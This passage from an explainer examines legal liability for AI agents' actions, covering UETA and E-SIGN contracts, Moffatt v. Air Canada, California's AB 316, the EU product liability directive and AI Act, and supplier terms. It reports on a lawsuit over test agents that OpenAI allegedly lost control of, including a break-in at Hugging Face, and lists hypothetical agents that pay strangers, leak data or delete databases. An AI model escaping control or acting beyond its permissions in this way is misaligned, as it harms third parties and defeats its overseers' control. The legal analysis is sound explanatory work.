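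In June, the evaluation continued because on-call staff saw no need to stop it. OpenAI now expects on-call teams to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. It is also building a way to end an evaluation automatically if nobody responds.

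## How the law assigns liability for what agents do

A court can't order the refund agent to pay the family its $120, because the law doesn't treat software as a legal person, meaning someone who can hold property, make contracts and go to court. Courts therefore attribute the agent's acts to a person or a company.

If a shop assistant sends a refund to the wrong card, the shop is normally liable, and the assistant may be too. The law firm Proskauer points out in *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI* that a human agent who goes rogue can sometimes be liable, but an AI tool can't. That leaves the companies that built, supplied or used the AI agent, and which of them has to pay depends largely on the kind of claim.

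### Contracts that no person reviewed

American law has had a rule for contracts made by software since the early days of online shopping. A national conference of state law commissioners drafted the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999) as a model for the states. It defines an "electronic agent" as a program used independently to start an action or respond to messages "without review or action by an individual". The drafters had online bookshops in mind, but the refund agent also fits the definition. According to Proskauer, every state except New York has adopted the act, and New York has a similar law.

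Under Section 14, a contract can arise between two electronic agents "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did, in the wording of Ohio's version, which Trellis reproduces. It can also arise between an electronic agent and a person. Suppose the refund agent offers the family $120 if they give up their claim to a replacement, and they accept. The shop can't get out of the agreement by showing that no employee read it. The federal E-SIGN Act sets a similar rule and adds that the agent's action must be "legally attributable to the person to be bound".

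Both laws leave it to ordinary contract law to decide whether the agent's words amounted to a promise and whether a mistake cancels it. If the agent offered a $12,000 refund for a $120 lamp, the shop could argue that the customer must have noticed the error. The shop would find it harder to get out of a $240 offer, because the customer might reasonably think it was refunding both lamps.

Section 10 of the act covers errors, but it gives the shop little help. A customer who makes a mistake while dealing with an electronic agent can undo the transaction if the agent offered no chance to correct it, as long as the customer reports the mistake promptly and returns anything received. This rule covers only people's own mistakes, so a shop whose agent entered 240 instead of 120 can't use it. Under another rule, if the shop and its payment company had agreed to confirm every amount and one of them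 skipped the confirmation, the other may be able to undo an error that the check would have caught.

All this depends on treating the agent as a tool. The commissioners explain in their comments that whoever uses a tool is generally responsible for the results, because the tool "has no independent volition of its own". They also foresaw that AI might one day act "autonomously, and not just automatically", and left it to the courts to adapt the definition if that happened.

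Proskauer sees room to argue that liability should shift from the user to the programmer. Another comment traces the intention behind an automated contract to the "programming and use of the machine", and the company that programs an agent may not be the one that uses it. A provider could, for example, design a shopping agent to favour a partner's products over better offers. Proskauer doubts that such a mismatch between the programmer's aims and the user's would be enough to shift liability. The argument looks even weaker for the refund agent, because the customer deals only with the shop and can't know who programmed the agent.

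### An airline's chatbot

A Canadian case concerned wrong information rather than a contract. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced bereavement fares. The chatbot answered that passengers who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page that gave the opposite rule. Moffatt bought two flights at full price and applied for the reduction six days after the first purchase, but the airline refused.

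British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, decided *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) under the law of negligent misrepresentation. It found that the airline owed Moffatt, a customer, a duty of care, that its chatbot's answer was misleading, and that the airline hadn't taken reasonable care to make the answer accurate. Moffatt had reasonably relied on the answer and lost money as a result. The airline had to pay C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

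Air Canada argued that it couldn't be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, rejected this, writing that it in effect made the chatbot "a separate legal entity". Those words were Rivers's summary of an argument the airline had hardly explained, though news reports later attributed the phrase to the airline.

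The case carries less legal weight than its fame suggests. Other courts don't have to follow a small-claims tribunal's decisions, and Air Canada didn't describe how its chatbot worked or supply the contract terms it wanted to rely on. The Canadian lawyer Barry Sookman describes the decision as an incremental step beyond earlier law on pre-programmed tools.

It also gives businesses two defenses. Negligence requires a lack of care, so a shop that had tested its agent thoroughly could argue that one rare false statement didn't make the shop careless. And the damages cover only what the customer lost by believing the statement. If the refund agent wrongly promised $240 and the family didn't act on the promise, they would have no loss to claim. If they threw away the intact lamp because they thought the shop was paying for both, they would have lost $120.

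### California bars one defence

In 2025 California ruled out the argument that Rivers had read into Air Canada's case. California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) added section 1714.46 to the state's Civil Code, and the law firm Baker Botts gives its starting date as 1 January 2026. The important wording is short:

| Part of the law | Wording | Applied to the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
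| Who it covers | A defendant who "developed, modified, or used artificial intelligence" that allegedly caused the harm | The model's provider, a contractor who adapted the agent, and the shop |
| What it bars | "It shall not be a defense, and the defendant may not assert," that the AI "autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff" | "Nobody told the agent to pay that card" |
| First exception | "Any other affirmative defense, including evidence relevant to causation or foreseeability" | The bank misdirected a correct payment |
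| Second exception | "Other evidence relevant to the comparative fault of any other person or entity" | The contractor's order search returned the wrong order |

The definition of AI covers systems that infer from their input how to produce an output, so it would include both the model inside the state machine and a model-directed agent. The law makes no exception for small companies.

Its practical effect is modest. The California Senate Judiciary Committee wrote in its analysis of the bill, *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), that it knew of no defendant who had won with this defence. Customers still have to prove every element of their case. Two business groups, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, feared that courts would read the bill as a ban on any evidence about how an AI behaved. The Senate then added the two exceptions, which the California Legislature's later analysis presents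 as a clarification.

The exception for foreseeability requires courts to make a fine distinction. If the agent emails the family's new address to a stranger, the shop may not avoid liability by arguing that the agent acted on its own, but it may present evidence that nobody could have expected an agent with a clean test record to do this. A shop that had seen the same leak in testing could hardly make that argument, so keeping test results can help the customer as much as the shop.

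### Software as a product in the EU

Under European Union law, a manufacturer pays for damage caused by a defective product even if it wasn't careless. *Directive 2024/2853* (2024) replaces a 1985 directive on this liability. It covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, according to a summary in the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*, and member states have until that date to write it into national law. Older products stay under the old rules, although an update that substantially modifies a product can count as putting a new one on the market.

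"Product" now includes software, whether the buyer installs it or uses it over the internet, and the provider of an AI system counts as its manufacturer. Free and open-source software is exempt if its developers supply it outside any commercial activity. A company that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control is liable as its manufacturer.

An agent bought to run a family's heating might learn the family's habits and, in its second winter, override a temperature limit and start a fire. A court deciding whether the agent was defective must consider its ability to keep learning after the sale. The directive's recitals, which explain its purpose, add that a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm. Such unpredictability therefore doesn't release the manufacturer from paying compensation, though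 Matthias thought it could leave nobody morally responsible.

Manufacturers can normally defend themselves by showing that the defect probably arose after the sale. This defence fails if the cause was software or an update under the manufacturer's control, or the lack of an update needed to keep the product safe. The manufacturer of the heating agent could still argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, although member states may remove that defence.

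The family has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, which is hard when the cause lies in a model's weights. To make this easier, the directive lets a court order the manufacturer to disclose evidence once the family has a plausible case. The court will presume a defect if the manufacturer doesn't disclose it, or if the product broke mandatory safety rules or obviously malfunctioned. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the family needs to show only that a defect or a causal link is likely. The manufacturer can rebut each presumption.

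Only natural persons can claim, and only for certain losses:

| Covered | Not covered |
|---|---|
| Death and injury, including medically recognised psychological harm | Purely financial loss |
| Damage to property, including property with mixed private and professional use | Property used only for professional purposes, and the defective product itself |
| Destroyed or corrupted private data | Data used for professional purposes |
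| | Breaches of privacy and discrimination, taken by themselves |

Almost all of the refund agent's likely failures fall in the right-hand column. A missing $120 is a financial loss, a leaked address is a breach of privacy, and the shop's order database is professional data. The directive will matter much more for agents that control machines or look after people's private files.

### A withdrawn directive and the AI Act

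The European Commission proposed a second directive in 2022, the AI Liability Directive, for claims based on fault. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault had caused the system's output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. Claims in the EU for compensation over careless use of AI therefore still depend mainly on national law.

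The EU's AI Act of 2024 is sometimes mistaken for a liability law. It gives duties to providers and deployers, and authorities can fine companies that neglect them, but it creates no general right to compensation:

| Kind of AI | Provider's duties | Deployer's duties |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose models, since August 2025 | Document the model and adopt a copyright policy | None specific to this category |
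| Systems that talk to people, since August 2026 | Design the system so that people know it is an AI, unless this is obvious | None for an ordinary customer service agent |
| High-risk systems | Manage risks, keep technical documentation, and design for logging and human oversight | Follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, and keep its logs for at least six months |

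The duties for high-risk systems were originally due to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them, to 2 December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. An agent that only settles complaints about broken lamps probably isn't high-risk, so the shop's main concern is making sure customers know they are writing to an AI.

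A deployer can also become a provider, for example by putting its own name on a high-risk system or substantially modifying it. The Act can also affect compensation indirectly, because breaching a mandatory safety rule can support a presumption under the product liability directive that a product is defective.

### Who bears the cost under the supplier's terms

The shop may have to pay the family and then be unable to recover the money from anyone. Proskauer reports that the terms for early agent devices disclaimed responsibility for what the devices did. Many also required users to indemnify the supplier, or cover its costs, if someone else sued over their use of the device. Proskauer expects courts to look at such terms first when a user and a developer disagree about who should pay.

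Caps on liability can have a similar effect. Suppose the provider's terms limit its liability to what the shop paid it over the past year. A shop that handles 1,000 refunds a month and pays the provider about seven cents for each pays about $840 a year. That would cover seven misdirected refunds of $120, but with a 1% error rate the shop would expect ten in a month.

A supplier can use contract terms to limit its liability only so far. American courts sometimes refuse to enforce online terms that the user had little chance to see, or terms that are unconscionably one-sided. Under the EU directive, a manufacturer can't use a contract to exclude or limit its liability to an injured person. The family also never agreed to the provider's terms, so those terms can't take away its claim against the shop. But much of this protects consumers, and a shop that buys as a business will usually have to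 negotiate its protection before it signs. AB 316 doesn't change that, because it restricts what defendants may argue in court and leaves companies free to divide the cost between them.

### California's case against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the break-in at Hugging Face and other incidents. No court has yet ruled on the allegations. In the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, Bonta argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to test models it knew were dangerous, and did so in a flawed environment without proper oversight. He dismisses talk of "rogue" AI as science fiction. Under this theory, OpenAI would be liable for how it ran its tests, even though nobody ordered the attack.

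The complaint relies on two general laws. The Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards. Public nuisance law covers interference with rights that a community shares, and Bonta alleges that OpenAI's testing endangers anyone who relies on a computer connected to the internet. California's AI safety law was of little use because it didn't cover the hack, as Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*.

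California wants the court to end the alleged practices, order restitution, and make the defendants give up any profits from them. It also wants $2,500 from each defendant for every proven violation of the Unfair Competition Law. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the complaint alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents in more than 80 incidents during testing, but had disclosed only 27 publicly.

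If OpenAI's public statements left out most of the incidents, that could support the claim that it misled people. But to show that the July attack was foreseeable, California needs evidence of incidents that OpenAI knew about before July, and the total number of incidents doesn't separate those from later ones.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit appears to single out the company over a problem every major AI lab has identified. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) also quotes him listing steps OpenAI has taken since, including publishing technical and independent reports and strengthening its safeguards. Those steps may affect which orders a court thinks necessary, but they can't show that the safeguards in July were adequate. Bonta also accuses OpenAI of obstructing his investigation by withholding details,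 while Pusateri says the company has engaged constructively with his office.

Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June over ChatGPT. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) lists negligence and strict liability among the grounds. Strict liability doesn't depend on carelessness, so Florida is asking an American court for something close to what the EU has now put into legislation. Congress may also act. Law360 reports that several senators from both parties have called for civil and criminal liability for makers and users of advanced models.

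### Four failures of the refund agent

A customer's claim is usually against the shop, while the shop's own losses lead to claims against others. The details vary between countries.

| Failure | Likely defendant | Legal basis | Disputed point |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Wrong promise:** the agent offers $240 when the shop owes $120 | The shop | A contract made by an electronic agent, or negligent misrepresentation | Whether the customer noticed the mistake, or lost anything by relying on the offer |
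| **Unauthorised payment:** the agent sends $240 to a stranger without approval | The stranger, if the shop wants its money back; the shop, if the family is still waiting for its refund | Recovery of money paid by mistake; the shop's original debt to the family | Whether the stranger has already spent the money in good faith, and whether the provider has to cover any shortfall |
| **Leaked data:** the agent emails the family's new address to another customer | The shop, and possibly a company that processed the data for it | In the EU, the right to compensation under the General Data Protection Regulation; in the US, negligence or state privacy law | Whether the safeguards were adequate, and what harm the family can prove |
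| **Destroyed data:** the agent deletes the order database | The provider or the hosting company, sued by the shop | Their contracts with the shop | Whether a liability cap applies, and how much of the loss is the shop's own fault for issuing a login that could delete everything |
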